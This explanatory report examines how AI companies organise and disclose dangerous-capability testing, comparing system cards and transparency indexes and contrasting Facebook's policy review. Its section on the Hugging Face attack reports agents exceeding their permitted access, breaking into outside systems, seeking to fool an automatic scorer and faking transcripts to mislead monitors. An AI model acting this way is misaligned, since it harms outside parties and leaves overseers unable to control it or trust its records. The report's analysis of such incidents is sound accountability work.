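Policy staff later shaped OpenAI's testing. Miles Brundage joined the policy team as a research scientist and later became head of policy research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits the teams he led with starting the company's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards.

OpenAI assigned testing for the most dangerous capabilities to a more technical group. In October 2023 it announced the Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, a machine learning professor at MIT. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head of Preparedness within Safety Systems, a technical department. The job covered capability tests, models of how harm might occur, and safeguards. This arrangement keeps testers away from lobbyists but gives them a different stake in the results, since a person responsible for both the tests and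 the safeguards has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

In 2026, the Safety Advisory Group still reviewed this work and advised OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI said in an August report that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's safety practices. The report does not mention a way for testers to take a result to that committee without going through management, and Anthropic has not published one for its own board either.

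### Pressure on time and thresholds

Placing capability testing with the technical staff did not protect testers from launch schedules. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people familiar with the matter. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months before that August. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

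In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation justifies less testing time for multiple-choice tests, which a computer can run overnight, but less so for elicitation, because testers need time to notice why a model failed and try something else. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, which is longer than OpenAI's staff reportedly had for all their safety tests of GPT-4o.

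That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions help, since a company that has to announce a change will face questions about it. But the revision still lets a competitor's behavior affect what OpenAI requires after a dangerous result, even if the testers' findings are the same.

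### What staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI employees traced the behavior back to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model internally. The model was running as many separate agents, which are copies that carry out tasks with software tools and little human direction. Some agents that could not complete their tasks with the files available began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service, and over time the notes became an unintended message board.

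OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes several occasions on which people at the company saw part of what was happening:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
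| July 5 | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led to passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face | Staff stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8, a day after the tests resumed, and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

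On-call responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI wrote that on July 5 and 6 the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The information thus failed to reach those leaders even though it did not have to pass from a technical department to a policy one. There is no public evidence that a lobbyist or press officer tried to suppress it.

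The setting may partly explain this. Security staff normally treat a break-in attempt as an emergency, but a hacking test is supposed to produce break-in attempts. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had let some of the models reason for far longer than its products do. The longer a model worked, the more likely it was to use the board. Eliciting the models' full abilities therefore made the test more dangerous, while making dangerous behavior easier to mistake for an expected part of it.

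OpenAI acknowledged that behavior like this does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require several specialist teams. The team that saw it in late May might have taken it for a curiosity of training, and the people who responded in June might have taken it for a noisy test. Someone who had both reports could have recognized a pattern. But it is unclear from OpenAI's report whether anyone had both, or whether the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group knew anything before July 19. The case is therefore evidence about OpenAI's technical organization as a whole, and only indirectly about Preparedness.

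The company's new rules address this weakness. They are supposed to specify which behavior staff must escalate, who responds and who can stop a test. If responders cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This requires staff to justify continuing a test, whereas on June 27 they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it.

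OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That may be true, but the company worked on its detection after learning what the models had done, which makes this incident easier to catch than the next one. Detection also wasn't the only problem, since the June alert worked but the people who investigated it reached the wrong decision. Anthropic, whose testers sit outside the technical side, did no better. The earliest incident in its July report went unnoticed for about three months.

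### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

One day is fast, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But the decision was easier because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in its evidence, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long. The earlier signs are a better test of how readily the company discloses problems that outsiders have not noticed. OpenAI told the maker of the shared service about a security flaw on July 6, but the public first learned from a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 that the message board had originated in May.

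The full technical report followed on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the missed warnings and notes that OpenAI was delaying Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. OpenAI also admitted that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings, and called the attack misaligned behavior, while Anthropic was still telling Congress that its own incidents resulted mainly from a misconfiguration. OpenAI's technical staff therefore gave a franker account of their models than Anthropic did, although it came late.

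Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents and the alarming messages it had shown at Black Hat. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own. The report also gives little detail about who knew what, which matters more for judging OpenAI as an organization. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing its handling of such incidents. Its outside lawyers were "key partners" in the response, and the company was facing inquiries from state attorneys general, so it had legal reasons to be careful about naming the people who let the test go on.

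### What METR could investigate

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. OpenAI soon invited METR to its offices. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days there. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice, and it gave them more data after they pointed out that theirs was incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

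*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues disagreed, writing that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

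The two reports also differ on how well the agents hid their actions. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders or monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making one command look like another. The faking was small in scale, and the two statements may refer to different records. Still, OpenAI's report alone gives a more reassuring picture. The outside researchers had not seen that report before publication, so they could not resolve the difference.

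OpenAI had the right to remove any information from METR's report that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their access and say whether a removal mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their findings. This openness makes the report more credible, though readers still cannot see what they would have written without that worry.

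The investigation's scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. It excluded the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation, and the company's planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues therefore independently checked what the agents did, but nobody outside OpenAI checked why the warnings went no further. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's own review. The committee may have asked who knew in May, but it has not published an answer.

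### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), demanding information the company had not volunteered. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance.

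The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. The published record supports "missed" for the leaders who did not know about the board, which suggests a communication problem. The June decision is harder to classify. Ignoring a sign implies a choice, but the responders saw the sign and judged that it did not matter. Nothing public shows that they did so to protect a launch or a deadline.

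The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the August report had not given. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most a third of them. Most of the others may have been trivial, since an agent that opens one forbidden web page could count as a loss of control. But according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. In August OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario". With more than 80 incidents alleged, that is harder to accept without the details, even if none of the others was as bad.

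OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The court has not yet ruled on the complaint's allegations.

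The state wants civil penalties, court orders to stop the alleged practices, and any profits OpenAI made from them. The state bases part of its case on OpenAI's assurances that the company tested dangerous models in secure conditions. A company facing such a claim has a reason to let lawyers edit what its testers publish about the next incident, whichever department the testers work in.

### Economic research under the head of global affairs

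OpenAI placed its economists differently from its capability testers. The Economic Research team, which studied questions such as whether AI will take people's jobs, had been part of AGI Readiness, a group led by Brundage that studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more powerful AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, the company broke up the group and moved the economists under its new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, a political strategist known for damage control who, as chief global affairs officer, was responsible for OpenAI's dealings with governments.

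In December 2025, WIRED reported that this research had drifted toward advocacy. Its sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, in which he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left in recent months.

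OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal message, arguing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it also puts AI into the world, should help solve the problems it raises.

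Kwon's argument has some appeal, because a company that announced mass unemployment and kept selling the cause of it would look irresponsible. As a rule for publication, however, it would favor good news. The company could immediately publish a finding that AI saves workers an hour a day, but would have to hold back a finding that AI eliminates their jobs until someone had a plan. The published research would become too optimistic even if nobody falsified a result.

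The evidence that this happened is thinner. Cunningham knew the work from the inside, but neither he nor WIRED's other sources publicly identified a completed study that OpenAI had suppressed. The complaints came after the change in reporting line, which suggests a connection, but Brundage had complained about publication limits while the economists were still in his group. He wrote that outsiders examined OpenAI's work from so many angles that he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much". Lehane's supervision therefore cannot be the whole explanation. By 2024, OpenAI was already so famous that an awkward paper by any employee could make news.

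Brundage also left because he wanted to be less biased, a concern that applies to research in any part of a company. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He also complained that people dismissed company insiders' warnings about rapid progress as hype. Cunningham made a similar move, and METR's *Tom Cunningham* lists him as a member of its technical staff who works on measuring AI abilities.

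OpenAI's economists have since published on the subject that Cunningham's colleagues said had become sensitive. *The AI jobs transition framework*, from April 2026, warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". The study put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk, according to an article carried by Morningstar, which contrasted it with gloomier forecasts. Its publication is evidence that OpenAI does not forbid bad news about jobs. But the study also describes publishing data and OpenAI's industrial policy proposals as parts of the same effort to help society adapt. An outside economist can check the study's method and figures, but not whether the team chose to leave out a more alarming estimate.

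## What the companies' test reports leave out

Readers of a company's capability tests, like readers of its economic research, see only the results the company chose to publish. System cards are the fullest public record of these tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all release them in some form. If placing testers in a policy division changes what the public learns, Anthropic's reports should differ from the others.

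### Five reports compared

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, includes notes on how nine companies tested their leading models. The table summarizes the notes on five of them. The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, and xAI's card dates from November 2025.

| Company and model | Dangerous abilities tested | Human baseline | Elicitation described | Verdict, and what would have changed it |
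|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Weapons, hacking, AI research, sabotage, influence campaigns | Expert scoring in biology | Longer reasoning, software tools, versions that do not refuse | Unsure about the lower weapons threshold, so safeguards applied; for AI research, a sustained doubling of speed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception | Scientists with PhDs on some biology tests | Repeated attempts, tools, versions that refuse less | High in biology and hacking; numerical cutoffs on some biology tests |
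| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons, hacking, AI research, deception, manipulation | Human solutions to research tasks | A longer-reasoning mode, tools, multi-step prompting | Below every formal level, but past an early-warning level in hacking |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | None listed | Repeated attempts, tools, versions that refuse less | High risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
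| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Weapons knowledge, hacking, deception | Some | Safeguards removed | No risk level assigned |

All five companies gave scores for at least some tests, but a score means little without a comparison. OpenAI provided a good one for its laboratory troubleshooting test, which has three questions on each of 52 procedures that experts wrote up. It gave the test to 12 scientists with PhDs, and the scientist at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Meta mostly compared its model with other models, which shows whether its model is ahead but not whether any of the models is dangerous.

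xAI reported no test of whether its model could automate AI research, and it described the least elicitation. This matches its written commitments. In METR's comparison of safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised to try to draw out a model's full ability, but xAI did not. Google put much of its explanation in a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, and referred readers there. It also altered Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests, though it described the changes.

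The companies disclosed least about what result would have worried them. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate, usable information about weapons but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages. Readers cannot tell how complete the instructions would have to be to count as sufficient. The companies have some excuse for avoiding exact figures. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. But a company that has decided a model is below a threshold must have used some standard, and it could describe that standard even if it was rough.

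Companies sometimes publish test scores but base their conclusions about a model on other evidence. Anthropic reported how Opus 4.7 did on a set of AI research tasks. To decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for automated research, however, it relied on the trend in its models' overall ability and on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment of whether Opus 4.7 could replace the company's researchers. That judgment drew on conversations with employees and on the model's everyday use. This may well be better evidence than a benchmark, but an outsider who checked the scores would not be checking the basis for Anthropic's decision.

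None of the five companies reported a human uplift trial on its model in the table. In such a trial, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare the two groups' performance. This kind of test comes closest to showing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic had run trials with Opus 4.7's predecessor, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized one since GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in a physical laboratory with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had replaced that model by the time it discussed the preliminary results. These trials are slow and expensive, so companies have a reason to rely on written tests for each new model.

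### When the reports appear

A test report published after the model's release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to adopt the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish information about its models' risks. Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later they had not appeared. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company said it had run tests internally.

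OpenAI published its Astra card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 with its card two days earlier. Google's record has also improved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described that model's safeguards on October 13, and Google's full safety report is dated the same month.

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, is less consistent. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company reported on weapons, hacking and manipulation. It launched Grok 4.5 in July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that there was no model card. If that is right, the company added one later. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it describes the document's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, so that customers know where it is most useful. This is a reasonable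 thing to tell customers, but it is a different purpose from establishing whether the model is safe to release.

A card can also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the release, including a wrong setting in the description of one result. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the Astra card saying that it had revised some of its alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Because both companies date their changes, outsiders can see which results the cards included at launch.

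### Strong scores and missing arguments

In 2025, critics argued that the companies' reports mostly did not support their safety claims. They said a company would publish impressive scores and announce that its model lacked some dangerous ability, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. They did not claim that the models were dangerous.

OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of its o3 model's biology knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

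That conclusion could have been right, since written advice may not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill. But OpenAI did not show how it had reached the conclusion or what score would have changed it, so readers could have accepted every number in the report and still concluded the opposite.

The second example concerns elicitation. Anthropic tested two successive models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported scores of 0.21 for the older and 0.24 for the newer. METR had already tested the older model on the same tasks and got 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model (0.30) was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models (0.03). Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. When Google recalculated the result of its own AI research test to give the model several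 attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. With differences this large, a low score may reflect the testing method more than the model's ability.

A badly run test can still lead to the right decision. Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests weren't good enough to show it. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%, though the model still wasn't dangerous.

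### What has improved since 2025

OpenAI now does more of what the critics asked for. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* explained that the models fell short of the Critical level in hacking because they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. A later result could overturn that claim, and when Astra did better against such targets a few months later, OpenAI changed its verdict. The threshold's wording was still loose, but readers could at least follow why Astra was rated Critical and its predecessor was not.

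Meta's reporting started out worse and has improved more. In 2025 it said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks, but it published no results. For Muse Spark it published a long report, let the model try hacking puzzles up to 30 times, and admitted it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a biological or chemical attack if released without safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

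Anthropic still uses comparisons with other models to argue that a new model is low-risk, a practice the critics disliked. In 2025 it repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it had released under stricter safeguards. This did not establish that Sonnet 4 was safe, since a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. This argument is better because it compares Opus 5 with a model Anthropic considered low-risk. It also saves work when a company releases a new model every few weeks. But any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5, and a model that is no more capable overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

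The index's reviewers, seven outside experts, found in July that companies still rarely gave numerical thresholds. They also complained that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they chose which risks to test.

### Before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Testing a model without these safeguards measures what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the model's weights, while testing it with them measures what an ordinary user can get. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should report both results, and tested four models to show why.

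They could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
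| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think that o1 and GPT-4o posed the same risk, and one who saw only the second would think that o1 was as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored much higher on the chemistry questions and would be more useful to anyone who broke its safeguards. The table is weak evidence about current risk because the models are old and the chemistry questions are only a stand-in for real weapons work. It does show that the same models can rank differently on the two measurements.

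Test results measured after safeguards are added can be especially misleading when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company might detect and ban that person first. If it doesn't, the harm depends on how useful the answer is, which only a test done before safeguards are added can show.

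Reporting only the result before safeguards can make a well-protected model look as dangerous as an unprotected one, and it leaves readers unable to judge whether the protections work. Separating results before and after safeguards matters even more now that companies sell the same model with different protections. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 additional safeguards in biology and hacking, so readers cannot assume that Mythos 5.1 would refuse the same requests.

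Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported results for both protected versions of o1 and versions that seldom refused. Anthropic had reported results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, and Google had reported results only for protected versions of Gemini 1.5. Among the newer reports, Meta's is one of the clearest on this point because it gives a risk level for Muse Spark both before and after safeguards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* includes a section on refusing weapons requests, but refusal tests measure safeguards and cannot show what the model knows.

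### What the transparency indexes measure

Two indexes compare the companies numerically. For the AI Safety Index, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers. Reviewers graded each company in the areas they knew and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, then averaged the areas into an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

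| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |

Anthropic came first in every area except risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI narrowly led there, though both companies received the same letter grade, because it tested for more risks and used a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic had a clearer lead in information sharing, but the ten items in that area include a company's engagement with safety legislation and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A company's lobbyist can therefore raise its information-sharing grade by supporting a safety bill, even if its testers publish nothing more.

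The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. The scores also predate the reports on Astra, Argon and the newer Grok models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on a broader set of disclosures, including the data and other resources they use to build their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history, and shared no information about its model's risks or its efforts to reduce them. The larger developers scored in the middle. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work.

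Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own information to this index. Anthropic publicizes its models' dangers but did not submit information, so the researchers compiled its report themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

### Whether Anthropic published more

Anthropic's recent cards are long, with the latest running to more than 200 pages according to a LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. But the company moved its testers out of the policy division in March 2026, before it published the card for Opus 4.7 or any of its successors. The earlier reports are better evidence about testing done within the policy division, and they are the ones the critics were reading in 2025.

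Anthropic's reports had much the same faults as OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests without explaining what they meant or which ones mattered to its decision. It chose to publish results from tests run before safeguards were added, but not after. That choice fits a team with orders to warn the public, because results without safeguards are usually more alarming. It also fits the company's scaling policy, whose thresholds concern what a model can do.

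Other omissions made Anthropic's models look less alarming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed two of three simulated network attacks. When Opus 4 did better, Anthropic reported only that its performance was generally higher, omitting a figure that a team determined to frighten people would very likely have included.

Anthropic therefore published differently in some respects, but the evidence does not show that it published clearly more or less about its tests while its testers were part of its policy organization. The clearest difference was outside the system cards. The Frontier Red Team was instructed to seek an audience for its work and publicized it through a blog and conference talks, while OpenAI's testers had no comparable instruction.

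Even a clear difference in disclosure between companies would be hard to attribute to the testers' place in the organization. Anthropic's founders and staff might have favored disclosure regardless of where the testers worked within the company. The law has also changed. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their test results by the time they release a model. xAI (2025) wrote its current safety framework to comply with that law, five months after it released Grok 4 without a report.

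Customers also affect what companies disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Corporate buyers may demand documents that users of a free chatbot never ask for. A high score on a capability test can also help advertise a model. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced Google's strongest model by citing its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity", an area that Google's safety testers check for dangerous capabilities.

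Finally, there are only five companies, and only one put its main testing team under policy. Even if placement had no effect and the ranking were random, that company would come first one time in five. Comparing Anthropic before and after March 2026 would remove some cultural differences, but its models became much more capable at about the same time, and the California law had taken effect in January.

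### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Some omissions protect the public. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could design DNA that would get past the screening suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and publishing the successful designs would help an attacker. Others protect the test. OpenAI, for example, used 350 virology questions that SecureBio keeps private.

Neither reason applies to the most common gaps in these reports. A terrorist gains nothing from learning what score would have counted as dangerous, how many attempts the model had, or why the company dropped a test. Withholding these facts mainly spares the company awkward questions or the work of finding an answer.

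Elicitation is a harder case, because a prompt that draws out a dangerous ability in testing might do the same for a criminal. The company can still report how long its staff worked, what kinds of tools they used and whether the model refused, without printing the prompt. Tests of AI research ability are harder still. OpenAI measures whether its models can speed up AI research partly with 41 real bugs from its own experiments. The details could help competitors, and they might also help everyone build dangerous models faster. A company can therefore sincerely cite public safety while protecting a trade secret. Redactions in material that companies show to METR raise the same problem.

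A company can publish a threshold without revealing any test questions. OpenAI did so for Astra's virology test, publishing the 31% cutoff and the expert scores it was based on.

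## Facebook, where lobbying and content rules had one chief

Outsiders can rarely find out who decided what to leave out of an AI company's test report. They know much more about Facebook, because employees leaked internal documents and plaintiffs later obtained others through lawsuits. Facebook's organization also resembled Anthropic's earlier arrangement. Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, oversaw both the staff who lobbied governments and the staff who wrote the rules for what users could post.

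Facebook called its lobbying group public policy and its rule-writing group content policy. In a third group, the Integrity Teams, engineers and data scientists tried to reduce false news, spam and fake accounts. They worked in other parts of the company, but Kaplan's staff could stop their projects.

### How a proposed change went through review

Facebook's newsfeed favored posts that attracted likes, comments and shares. To change this ranking, an Integrity Team needed approval from its engineering managers and from representatives of public policy, legal, marketing and public relations. Employees nicknamed this process "Eat Your Veggies", according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). If the departments could not agree, they set out their positions and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg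 decided.

Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process, said it addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Kaplan said he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to vetting changes that might have unintended consequences. A company with billions of users needs some check of this kind, but Kaplan's department both judged whether changes were sound and was responsible for keeping Facebook on good terms with politicians.

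Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the newsfeed Integrity Team, wanted to limit the spread of posts that Facebook's most active accounts disproportionately favored. His proposal, called Sparing Sharing, reached Zuckerberg. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence on what other people saw than someone who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The change would shift influence from users on the far right and far left to those in the middle.

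Kaplan and other senior executives objected that the change could hurt innocent enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember using that example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%. He asked the staff not to bring him something like that again.

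The objection had some merit, but Facebook could have tried to measure how many harmless users the change would affect. Uribe left the company within the year. He told the Journal that he was frustrated with executives' narrow focus on American politics. He said that changes like his did affect conservatives more in the United States, but that the opposite was true in other countries.

Other projects ended in review. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that negative reviews from the policy team killed a system for classifying extremely polarized content.

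### A departing employee's memo

*Political Influences on Content Policy* (Cunningham, 2020), a memo that a departing employee posted inside Facebook, describes similar interference with rules already in force. According to the memo, policy and communications staff routinely gave their views on enforcement, new rules and algorithms, and often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. Its author appears to be Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025 complaining about advocacy in its research. If so, the complaints about the two companies are less independent than they look, because they come partly from the same person.

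The memo's best evidence concerns publishers that repeatedly shared false news. Facebook labeled these publishers "repeat offenders" and penalized them, but in early 2020 it reversed many of the labels after public policy staff challenged them. Most of the challenges were on behalf of large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU.

That imbalance could have arisen without favoritism. Facebook's own researchers had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. If most of the penalized publishers were conservative, most of the successful appeals would come from conservatives even under a fair process. The reasons staff wrote down are stronger evidence of favoritism. In one challenge, staff warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had not hesitated to complain publicly of bias against conservatives, which has no bearing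 on whether its stories were false.

In another case, in 2019, the anti-abortion group Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. An outside fact-checker rated the claim false. Republican senators complained, and Facebook filed a complaint with the fact-checkers' professional network because the reviewers had ties to advocacy groups. Without waiting for the network to rule, Facebook removed the rating and exempted the video from fact-checking under a draft rule that, as far as the memo's author knew, it never formally adopted. The network upheld the original rating but found that the reviewers should have disclosed their ties.

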